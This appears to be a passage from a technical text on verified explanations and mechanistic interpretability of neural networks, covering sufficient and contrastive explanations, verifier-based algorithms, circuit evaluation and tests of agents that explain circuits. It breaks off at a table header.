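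Ignatiev and colleagues use the example of a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read a text. It predicts "skips" if the text is long, or if it is a short follow-up by an unknown author, and "reads" otherwise. For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, the tree predicts "reads". Making the text long changes the prediction, and so does making it a follow-up by an unknown author, so the contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}. Picking one feature from each gives two minimal sufficient explanations, {length, thread} and {length, author}. Ignatiev and colleagues inspected the tree and concluded that the first was the only one, which shows how easy it is to miss an explanation without a systematic search, even on a small tree.

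### The domain is part of the claim

The toy network predicts class 1 at $(2, -3)$. Suppose first that both inputs can range from $-5$ to 5. If $x_2$ stays at $-3$ and $x_1$ falls to $-4$, both neurons in the first layer are off and both outputs are 0, so class 1 no longer has the higher output. If $x_1$ stays at 2 and $x_2$ rises to 3, the network predicts class 2. Neither feature is sufficient alone, so the only sufficient explanation contains both.

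Now suppose $x_1$ can't be negative, perhaps because it measures a distance. With $x_2$ fixed at $-3$ and $x_1$ between 0 and 5, $h_1$ lies between 3 and 8, and $h_2$ between 0 and 2. The weighted sum for $g_1$ is then at least $0.5 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.1$, and the one for $g_2$ is at most $-0.5 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = -1.3$. So $g_1$ is on, $g_2$ is off and the network predicts class 1, which means $x_2$ alone is sufficient in this domain.

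If in addition $x_2$ can't exceed 0.5, then $x_1$ alone is sufficient as well, because with $x_1 = 2$ the network predicts class 1 until $x_2$ reaches about 0.86. Changing both inputs can still alter the prediction, since the network predicts class 2 at $(0, 0.5)$.

| Range of $x_1$ | Range of $x_2$ | Minimal sufficient explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 | −5 to 5 | {$x_1$, $x_2$} | {$x_1$} and {$x_2$} |
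| 0 to 5 | −5 to 5 | {$x_2$} | {$x_2$} |
| 0 to 5 | −5 to 0.5 | {$x_1$} and {$x_2$} | {$x_1$, $x_2$} |

Every row has the same network, input, prediction and Integrated Gradients scores (1.0 and 1.5). Those scores do not show that both features are needed in the first domain or that $x_2$ is enough in the second. If each feature may change by at most 1, every input in the domain gets class 1, so the empty set is sufficient. A sufficient explanation must therefore state its domain, just as an attribution must state its baseline.

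### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a minimal explanation resembles the procedure that Gopinath and colleagues used for minimal assignments, except that the guarantee concerns the prediction and not an activation pattern. It starts with every feature fixed at its value in $x$ and goes through them one at a time:

1. Free the next feature, so that it can take any value in the domain.
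2. Ask the verifier whether the features that are still fixed guarantee the prediction.
3. If they do, leave the feature free. If the verifier returns a counterexample, fix the feature again.

The algorithm needs to try freeing each feature only once, because a counterexample found when freeing a feature still exists after other features are freed. With $n$ features, it makes $n$ calls to the verifier, or 784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. If a call times out, the algorithm has to keep that feature fixed, and the resulting set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

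The order in which features are freed can change the explanation. In the last domain of the table, freeing $x_1$ first gives {$x_2$}, and freeing $x_2$ first gives {$x_1$}. On larger inputs the explanations can also differ in size, so a minimal explanation may have far more features than the smallest one for the same prediction.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) classifies how hard the two underlying tasks are:

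| Task | Single-layer perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Find out whether a sufficient set of at most $k$ features exists | Polynomial time | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

For a co-NP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known algorithm can always rule one out efficiently. Finding a small sufficient set is harder still because it involves deciding whether there is a small set of features such that every input matching the original on those features gets the same class. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) cites proofs that even approximating the smallest explanation is hard. With $d$ features, guaranteeing one within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size is NP-hard for any $\alpha > 0$. These are worst-case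 results, and a particular network may be much easier.

The duality offers a way to find the smallest explanation when doing so is worth the effort. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes how to collect contrastive explanations and compute the smallest set that shares a feature with each of them. No sufficient explanation can be smaller than this set, so if the verifier proves the set sufficient, it is a smallest explanation. Otherwise, the counterexample gives another contrastive explanation to add to the collection.

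### Proving sufficiency on a smaller network

Each verifier call is easier on a network with fewer neurons. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, therefore merge neurons that behave alike, such as those whose outputs are always close to 1. The merged network computes a range for each class score that is guaranteed to contain the original network's score. If the lowest score in the predicted class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, the fixed features are sufficient for the original network too.

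When the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive. The algorithm then takes a counterexample from the merged network and runs it on the original. If the original network also changes its prediction, the feature must stay fixed. If not, the merging produced the counterexample, so the algorithm splits some merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 per cent of the neurons and adds 10 per cent at each step.

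Bassan and colleagues illustrate this on a small network with three inputs, where fixing only the third input is sufficient. But when they merge all three hidden neurons, the score of the predicted class ranges from 17 to 59 and that of the other class from 4 to 28, so the ranges overlap. After they split off one neuron, the ranges shrink to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22 and no longer overlap.

They tested the method on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The digit network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the other two are small convolutional networks. The domain allowed each free pixel to change by a very small amount, where pixel values normally run from 0 to 1. The table gives average times per image, and the share of explanations from two sampling-based methods that were in fact sufficient:

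| | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Deletion on the original network | 3.5 minutes | 31 minutes | 6.5 hours |
| With merging and splitting | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Anchors: sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS: sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |

Anchors took about a second or less per image. SIS was slow, and on the digits it took 5.4 minutes, longer than an exact explanation took. An anchor may have exceptions, so the low figures are consistent with how Anchors defines one. But anyone who read an anchor as a guarantee would have been wrong on at least three-quarters of these images, even though the pixels outside it were allowed to change only slightly.

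### Freeing many pixels at once

Testing pixels one by one is slow, and it is unsafe to test each separately and then free all those that pass. In the last domain of the toy example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each pass alone, yet freeing both allows the counterexample $(0, 0.5)$. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, avoid this by bounding the combined effect of a batch. For a set $A$ of free pixels and a rival class $i$, they compute numbers $b_i$ and $c_{ij}$ such that every input in the domain satisfies

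$$F_i(z) - F_c(z) \;\le\; b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij}$$

Here $F_i$ is the score for class $i$, $b_i$ bounds class $i$'s lead over class $c$ when no pixel changes, and $c_{ij}$ is the most that pixel $j$ can add to that lead. If the right-hand side is at most zero for every rival class, no rival can overtake class $c$, so all the pixels in the batch can be left free.

The task is then to free as many pixels as possible without exceeding a limit of $-b_i$ for each rival class. Each freed pixel uses up some of each limit. In the paper's example, two rival classes have limits of 10 and 20, and three pixels would use 2, 7 and 3 of the first limit and 8, 4 and 3 of the second. FAME starts with the pixel whose largest share of any limit is smallest, which is the third, at 30 per cent. It then frees the first, at 40 per cent. Freeing the second pixel as well would bring the total for the first class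 to 12, above its limit of 10, so that pixel stays fixed. FAME then recomputes the bounds on a narrower domain, where they are tighter, and looks for more pixels to free.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared this with VeriX+, a program from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) that tests blocks of features by binary search and uses an exact verifier. These are average explanation sizes, in features, and times:

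| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME's explanations may not be minimal, yet on three of the four networks they are smaller than the minimal ones from VeriX+, which shows that a minimal explanation can be larger than the smallest possible one. Boumazouza and colleagues call the reduction in size consistent, but FAME's explanations were larger on the fourth network, the fully connected one for traffic signs. All four networks are tiny, and the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons.

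The paper also tests FAME on a ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Each of the 1,024 pixels could change by up to 2/255. The exact method timed out or ran out of memory on every image. FAME's repeated batches took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 pixels on average, which leaves 548 in the explanation. For the complete procedure, which should free at least as many, the paper reports only 241 free pixels "across the full dataset" and doesn't explain the difference. With either figure, the explanation includes more than half of the pixels, and nobody has shown that it is minimal.

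### When the verifier cannot decide

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested a larger convolutional network, with 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255, the deletion approach took more than 7 hours per image and kept 731 of 1,024 pixels. The verifier found no counterexamples and timed out on every pixel kept, so the explanation did not show whether any of those pixels was needed.

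Their alternative divides the pixels into three groups. *Invariant* pixels can all change together without altering the prediction, *counterfactual* pixels are those for which the verifier found a change of class, and *unknown* pixels are those on which it timed out. The algorithm lets unknown pixels vary in later queries instead of fixing them, which gives the verifier a larger space to search and makes counterexamples easier to find. The total barely changed, at 733 pixels, but 467 of these were now counterfactual, and the time fell to 1.8 hours. A pixel may count as counterfactual only because unknown pixels changed along with it, so it may not belong to every minimal explanation. The averages for this network also come from only three images.

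Their program, FaVeX, reuses work from one query in the next and starts each search for a counterexample from the result of the last. On a CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, this cut the average time from 468 seconds with one-by-one deletion to 14 seconds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) similarly carries over combinations of neuron states that the verifier has already ruled out. Its search can also stop at any time and return the smallest sufficient set found so far. Queiroz and colleagues split a feature's range in half and simplify the network separately for each half. This saved up to 40 per cent of the time on deeper networks, but on smaller ones the extra bookkeeping often took more time than it saved.

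A developer who can still choose the model can also reduce the computation by choosing an additive one. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers networks that add up a separate function of each feature, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends this to functions of several features. The latter shows that even the smallest sufficient explanations become tractable if the interactions are few and overlap little. This doesn't help someone who has to debug an existing network of another kind.

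### Guarantees over unrealistic inputs

If the free pixels of an X-ray can take any value, most images in the domain are noise. A pixel may then stay in the explanation only because a noise image is a counterexample to leaving it out. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) acknowledges this criticism and points to methods that infer constraints on the inputs and consider only inputs that satisfy them. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proposes a second model, $\pi$, that outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for others. The guarantee then covers only inputs with $\pi(z) = 1$. In practice, $\pi$ is a trained model and makes mistakes. If it rejects a realistic image, the proof doesn't cover that image, and the explanation may leave out a feature that matters.

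Allowing only small changes to each pixel also keeps the images realistic, as in most of the experiments above, but it makes the claim much weaker. Suppose a verifier proved that the ink on an X-ray is sufficient for the label "disease" when every other pixel can change by at most 0.01. This would show that faint noise in the lungs does not affect the label, but not that the network would give the same label to another patient's lungs with the same ink. The second claim is more useful for debugging, and proving it requires a domain that includes other patients' lungs.

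A larger radius also leads to larger explanations. In Bassan and colleagues' experiments on digits, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. Explanation size also depended on the order in which features were considered. At a radius of 0.010, freeing the least sensitive pixels first gave 153 pixels, while going through the image in order gave 231.

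### Explanations too large to read

People can't learn much from a list of 700 pixels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for minimal sets of concepts instead, but this requires establishing that the network represents those concepts. The size of an explanation can also be informative. In the VeriX+ experiments, a digit classifier was given photographs and traffic signs, and explanation size was a better sign that an image wasn't a digit than the classifier's own confidence.

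The most common response is to accept some exceptions, as anchors do. A set $S$ is $\delta$-sufficient if a random input that agrees with $x$ on $S$ gets the same prediction as $x$ with probability at least $\delta$.

Allowing exceptions can make explanations smaller, but it makes the deletion algorithm unreliable, because fixing another feature can lower the probability that the model's output stays the same. Suppose that two features each take the value 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a model outputs A if both are 1 or neither is, and B otherwise. At the input $(1, 1)$ it outputs A. The probability of A is 5/9 if no feature is fixed, 1/3 if one is fixed at 1, and 1 if both are. If the required probability is $\delta = 0.5$, the algorithm cannot free either feature alone, so it returns both, although the empty set qualifies. For decision trees, finding a minimal explanation takes polynomial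 time if exceptions are not allowed, but is NP-hard if they are.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that the problem disappears if we average the probability over all inputs $x$. The average measures how often two inputs that agree on $S$ get the same prediction, and fixing more features can never lower it:

| Fixed features | Probability at $(1, 1)$ | Average over all inputs |
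|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| One | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The deletion algorithm therefore finds a minimal set, and on a fixed dataset it does so in polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including a neural network. But this set describes which features usually determine the model's predictions, so it may not explain the one prediction someone is debugging. Rare values in the dataset can also look sufficient, as they can with nuSHAP.

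### Several explanations for one prediction

A network may have many minimal explanations for one prediction, and the deletion algorithm returns only one, which depends on the order in which it tries to remove features. Even if the explanation for an X-ray contains only lung tissue, another minimal explanation may include the ink, so the model may still use it. Listing every minimal explanation would show whether any of them includes the ink, but there can be exponentially many.

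The contrastive question, whether the ink alone can change the prediction, takes less computation to answer. We fix every other pixel and call the verifier once. If it finds a counterexample, it returns an image with the same lungs, different ink and a different label, which a radiologist can look at. If it proves that there is none, no change to the ink alone within the domain can change this prediction, although changing the ink and the lungs together still might.

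## Testing claims about the inner parts of large models

Large language models are far too big for today's verifiers, so researchers study how these models work through experiments. They claim that some part of a model does a certain job, change that part while the model is running, and check whether the output changes as predicted. The experiment can refute the claim, but a pass supports it only for the inputs and changes tested.

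### Parts and interventions

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers contain *attention heads*, which move information from one token's position to another, and *MLPs*, blocks of neurons that process each position separately. A *circuit* is a subset of these parts and their connections that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour.

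Because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, researchers also look for internal features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that each represent one concept. One tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to reproduce the $N$ activations of one layer through a hidden layer with more than $N$ units, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers then treat each hidden unit as a candidate concept and try to work out what it responds to.

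*Ablation* sets a part's output to zero or to an average value to remove its contribution. *Patching* replaces the output with the same part's output on another input. The choice of replacement value can matter even in the toy network. At $(4, 3)$, the neuron $h_2$ is 7 and $y_1$ is $-0.2$, so the network predicts class 2. Setting $h_2$ to zero raises $y_1$ to 0.5, but setting it to 1.8, its average over the five inputs used earlier to learn a decision tree, raises $y_1$ only to 0.14. At $(2, -3)$, $h_2$ is already zero, so zero ablation changes nothing and would miss the neuron's effect on $y_1$. Patching in the 7 from $(4, 3)$ lowers $y_1$ from 2.5 to 1.1.

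### What a claim about a part should state

The claim that $h_2$ matters for class 2 is weak because ablating $h_2$ at $(4, 3)$ would confirm it whatever $h_2$ computes. A better claim specifies what the part computes, on which inputs, and how it affects later parts of the network. For example, for every input, $h_2$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and each unit increase in $h_2$ lowers the weighted sum for $g_1$ by 0.2 and raises the one for $g_2$ by 0.1. This claim predicts the exact output after any change to $h_2$, so many experiments could refute it.

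*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small transformer that outputs, at each position in a sequence, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For c, x, a it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The claim is that the first-layer MLP marks whether each token is "x", and that an attention head in the next layer averages these marks. To test the MLP's role, one patches its activation for an "x" into a position with another letter, and its activation for another letter into a position with an "x". If the claim is right, patching the activation for an "x" into the first position should change the outputs to 1, 1 and 2/3.

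An agent studying a model that flags spam keywords proposed a less sound test. It claimed that an MLP combined information from earlier tokens, and suggested patching the MLP, ablating one of its neurons and checking whether performance dropped. But performance could drop if the MLP mattered for any reason, even if it didn't combine information.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out the gaps between an observation and a claim about a mechanism, with examples from neuroscience:

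- *Information in a part may go unused.* A small classifier can often read a property, such as a grammatical one, from a model's activations even when the model doesn't need it for its task. To show that the model uses the information, one has to change it and see later computations change.
- *A part can matter without doing the job ascribed to it.* Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden change disrupts other regions too. In language models, later parts can partly compensate for an ablated attention head, so a small effect doesn't show that the head had a small role.
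- *Knowing what each part does leaves open how the parts depend on each other.* When researchers silenced one side of a motor area in mice, activity that prepares a movement soon recovered. It did not recover when they silenced both sides, which suggests that each side can restore the other.

Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of unit (a neuron, an internal feature or a circuit) as a hypothesis to revisit. For instance, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model may learn different individual features that still span much the same space. The framework is a guide to reasoning, and Hu and colleagues do not test whether following it leads to better explanations.

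### Three demands and the doctor neuron

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if it specifies an intervention whose result could disprove it. It is reproducible if it holds up across repeated analyses and on inputs unlike those that suggested it, and predictive if it specifies what will happen under untested conditions.

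The paper illustrates these demands with machine translation. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, and the model chose the masculine "el". The translation is valid because the masculine is the default in Spanish. The question is whether the model chose "el" because the person was a doctor.

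Suppose that in the training data all doctors are male and all males are doctors. Someone finds a neuron that controls whether the model writes "el", and it is active for every doctor in the data and for nobody else. The neuron could stand for "doctor", in which case the model picks the gender from the profession, which is a bias. It could also stand for "male", in which case it only expresses the gender of the person. Nothing in the training data separates these readings, and ablation doesn't help either, because removing the neuron would affect "el" in the same way on both. They differ only on people the data doesn't contain:

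| Person in the sentence | If the neuron means "doctor" | If the neuron means "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Active | Active |
| Female doctor | Active | Inactive |
| Male nurse | Inactive | Active |

Even if the neuron turns out to mean "male", this rules out only the neuron as the source of the problem. It was active for a doctor whose gender the sentence did not state, so an earlier part of the model may have inferred the gender from the profession.

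According to the paper, many current claims do not meet these demands. Intervening on an internal feature often changes several behaviours at once, or changes the intended one only on some inputs. In one case, researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature that controls refusals, and it did not carry over to ordinary web text. The paper rates four families of methods, and none gets a clear yes on all three demands. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and a "no" for reproducibility. These ratings are a position paper's judgement, but later experiments have measured some of the same problems.

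### Agents that explain circuits

Finding a circuit is now largely automatic, while working out what its parts do still takes people a lot of time. Khan and colleagues tested whether language models can do this second job. They took 84 small transformers, each trained to follow a known program, which gave them the true role of 163 parts. Their agent, HyVE, observes a part, proposes a role, writes and runs code for an intervention, and decides whether the result supports the proposal. If not, it tries again, up to three times in all. They ran it with four language models, Qwen3-Coder from 2025 and three from 2026:

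| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right type of role, out of five | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests, from 0 to 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

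On a sample of 17 parts, the first three models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations. Testing the proposals was harder. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed, so many of its tests produced no evidence. Newer models probably write more reliable code, which would reduce these failures but would not fix unsound test plans.

Skipping the tests lowered the share of correct task descriptions by only 1 to 14 percentage points, so a good guess was often enough. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without the prescribed steps. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 4 others it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model, so even a correct answer there is no evidence about the circuit.

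The ranking changed when Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on Llama-3-8B, which was not built for such tests. They examined ten parts of the model that seem to be involved in adding three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had given the best descriptions on the small transformers, got seven wrong. It often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it. The test covered only one circuit, but the result is a reason not to rely on benchmark scores alone when choosing an agent for a real model.

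An agent may also have memorized the published answer for a well-known circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an agent's explanations with those of experts on six circuit tasks. The agent looked competitive, but the comparison could not rule out memorization or informed guessing, and the experts' explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete.

### When the conclusion depends on the method

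Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured how much conclusions depend on the experimenter's choices. The study used flyvis, a model of fruit fly motion vision with 64 cell types and 604 classes of connection between them, based on the fly's anatomy. The model's developers released 50 trained versions. Dhawan intervened on each connection class separately in ten of these versions, for two behaviours, and recorded the true effect of each intervention.

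These effects can be used to check attribution methods that estimate them from gradients. One such method, edge attribution patching, normally estimates the effect of setting a connection's signal to zero. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the effects of replacing the signal with an average from other films. When Dhawan adapted the scores to that replacement, the correlation rose to 0.87. The mismatch mattered less for finding the most important connections. About 10 of the true top 20 were in the top 20 by the original scores, compared with 13 by the adapted scores.

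The intervention had a larger effect on which connections seemed sufficient. With all other connections set to zero, a step-by-step search found no set of up to 60 connections that could reproduce the behaviour in any of the ten networks. When the other connections instead kept their average signal for the same film, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only 3 of these sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The tiny circuits were an artefact, because the averages carried information about the film.

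The results also depended on whether circuits were described by cell types or by connections. For a test based on how motion-sensitive cells respond, Dhawan found sufficient sets in six of the ten networks by adding 4 to 9 cell types to a fixed core. When described by connections, the same solutions shrank to 13 to 31 added connections. Only two of the six sets of cell types still passed when the cells also had to respond with about the right strength. The search by cell type succeeded in 25 of the full set of 50 networks. Silencing the main motion-detecting cells ruined the behaviour in 40 networks but left it mostly intact in two. Dhawan concludes that a claim should name the model family, the intervention, the units of the circuit and the trained version for which it holds.

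Language models have the same problem. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small, an early language model, for circuits that pick out the indirect object of a sentence. Of 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into the sort of statement that providers might file under the EU's AI Act. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common in a small circuit in the late layers.

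Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs disagreed, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits. The searches therefore found some real structure, but not enough to make two competent analysts likely to agree. Mahale's results cover one model and one task.

### Rival explanations that pass the same test

Conflicting explanations of a network can all pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its outputs perfectly without the rest of the network. The neurons in each of these circuits could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 different ways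 on average.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when values from one input replaced those from another. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Passing therefore shows that the network behaves as if it ran the algorithm, but a different algorithm may pass equally well.

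Larger networks had more rival explanations, while networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer. Large language models are both big and trained on many functions, so it is hard to say how many rivals to expect in them. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having rival explanations need not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control the model. If two explanations predict the same result for a planned repair, someone debugging the model can use either. In the doctor example, the rival explanations imply different verdicts about bias, so someone has to find an input for which they predict different results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that an analysis may find one real pathway and miss others that produce the same behaviour.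 Most circuit searches also explain only a single output token, whereas many worrying behaviours develop over a long text.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

One way to regain a guarantee is to use an explanation as a step in a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 one-layer transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They wanted to prove a lower bound $b$ on accuracy over all inputs:

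$$\Pr_{x}\big[\text{the model's output on } x \text{ is the largest number in } x\big] \ge b$$

Running a model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million, gives its exact accuracy but would be infeasible for a larger task. Gross and colleagues therefore worked out how the models perform the task. The single attention head gives about 3.4 times more weight to a number than to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

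A shorter proof checks only simple sequences. For 7, 20, 3, 12, these end in 12, contain 20 and include at most one of the other two numbers. The structure of the model guarantees that if it is right on all of them, it is also right on the original. A still shorter proof groups together numbers well below the maximum and assumes the worst about what the head copies from them. These are the averages over the 151 models:

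| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | about $2^{47}$ |
| Simple sequences only | 95.3% | about $2^{25}$ |
| Small numbers grouped | 70.2% | about $2^{21}$ |

The simple sequences reduce the work by a factor of about four million and lower the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points. An ordinary ablation sets the unexplained parts of a model to zero or an average, whereas these proofs assume the values that would hurt accuracy most. This removes the arbitrary choice of replacement values, which was a problem in *FlyHack*. The proofs also provide a way to grade explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. Among proofs of about the same length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for models that fitted the explanation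 more closely.

The worst-case assumption also keeps the method from scaling. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but they did not know how the errors combined. They had to assume the worst combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound was not useful. Larger models have many more places where such errors can build up.

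### Circuits with guarantees

A verifier can also check a circuit directly if the model is small enough. Let $f_C$ be the network with everything outside the circuit $C$ fixed at constant values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* requires that

$$\text{for every } z \in Z:\quad \lVert f_C(z) - f(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

where $Z$ is a set of small neighbourhoods around known inputs. This is a property in the usual sense, and the verifier proves it by treating the circuit and the full network as one larger network with a shared input. The method applies the deletion algorithm to the network's parts instead of its input features. The table compares the results with circuits that passed only on sampled inputs:

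| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout $Z$ | Parts: sampled | Parts: proved | Time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs | 47% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 10% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most of the sampled circuits failed on inputs very close to ones they had passed on, and adding a few more parts prevented this. The same approach can prove that a circuit works for a whole range of values substituted for the parts outside it. Circuits found by setting those parts to zero or average values passed that test only 33 to 63 per cent of the time.

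Removing parts one at a time doesn't always give a smallest circuit. Suppose the output is the XOR of three parts, one equal to $x_2$ and two equal to $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it intact. The paper proves that this can't happen under certain conditions, one of which is that the replacement values include every value the permitted inputs can produce.

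For larger models, it is feasible to guarantee instead that a circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or swaps a few of the examples used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Certified Circuits* by rerunning the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeping only the parts it selects almost every time. The guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, but at the default settings for images it covers a change to just one example.

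They also tested the circuits on new kinds of input. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, they found a circuit for each of 100 classes and measured how often it recognised images of its own class. On ordinary photographs, the stable circuits were right 95 per cent of the time and the usual ones 83 per cent, and the stable ones were about half the size. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the stable circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the usual ones 60 per cent.

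The full model, however, gets only 7 per cent of the ImageNet-A photographs right, so the stable circuits give a different label from it on most of them. A circuit that kept only evidence in favour of "crocodile" might label almost anything a crocodile, and a test on crocodile photographs alone would not reveal this. A circuit that classifies these photographs correctly also leaves out whatever makes the full model fail on them, so it is little help to someone trying to find the cause.

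## Which properties help in debugging

Most of the countless properties that a network satisfies do not help in finding bugs. For instance, the rules that guarantee "clear of conflict" in the aircraft system do not show whether that advice was right. What a property can reveal depends mainly on its postcondition, and each kind of postcondition requires something different from the developers.

### Choosing the postcondition

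A postcondition on the predicted class is the easiest to use because it needs only unlabelled inputs, while one on correctness also needs their true labels. A safety bound restricts the output, for example by ruling out a sharp left turn, and an engineer has to set the limit.

TaxiNet, a network that tracks the centre line of a runway for an aircraft, needs both true values and limits. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's sideways distance $y_0$ from the line and its angle $y_1$ to the line. There are no classes to get right or wrong, so someone has to decide how large an error is acceptable. Domain experts set these limits:

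$$|y_0 - y_0^{\text{ideal}}| \le 1.0\ \text{m} \quad\text{and}\quad |y_1 - y_1^{\text{ideal}}| \le 5^\circ$$

The network's average errors on test images were 0.366 m and 1.645 degrees. Both are well within the limits, but averages don't show which images exceed a limit or what those images have in common.

Another drawback of correctness is that a verifier can't prove it for new inputs, because nobody has supplied their true labels. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman had this problem with a network that predicts how much noise an aerofoil makes. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.192 of the true value, and used Prophecy to extract rules for correct predictions. For the proof, they had to use a different postcondition, which requires the output to lie between the lowest and highest outputs among the training inputs that satisfy the rule, with a margin of 0.192 at each end.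 Proving this rules out extreme outputs, but an output inside the range can still be wrong. The margin is also less meaningful than TaxiNet's limits, because it is just the network's average error on the training data.

### What makes a property useful

A property extracted from data should hold on new data, and its precision there needs to be compared with the *base rate*, which here is the share of all inputs on which the model is right. If the model is right on 98 per cent of inputs, a rule that picks inputs at random will have a precision of about 98 per cent for right outputs. A rule separates right outputs from wrong ones only if its precision is clearly above the base rate.

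Coverage matters because a rule that fits one image does little more than describe that image. But wide coverage and high precision are not enough. Prophecy's rule for the digit 5 had both, yet it nearly restated the prediction. A person also has to be able to read the rule, or at least see what the inputs it covers have in common. The rule should also affect what the developer does next, such as which images they collect or which inputs they reject.

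Few properties do well on all of these criteria, and the best choice depends on the suspected bug:

| Suspected bug | Property to look for | Next step |
|---|---|---|
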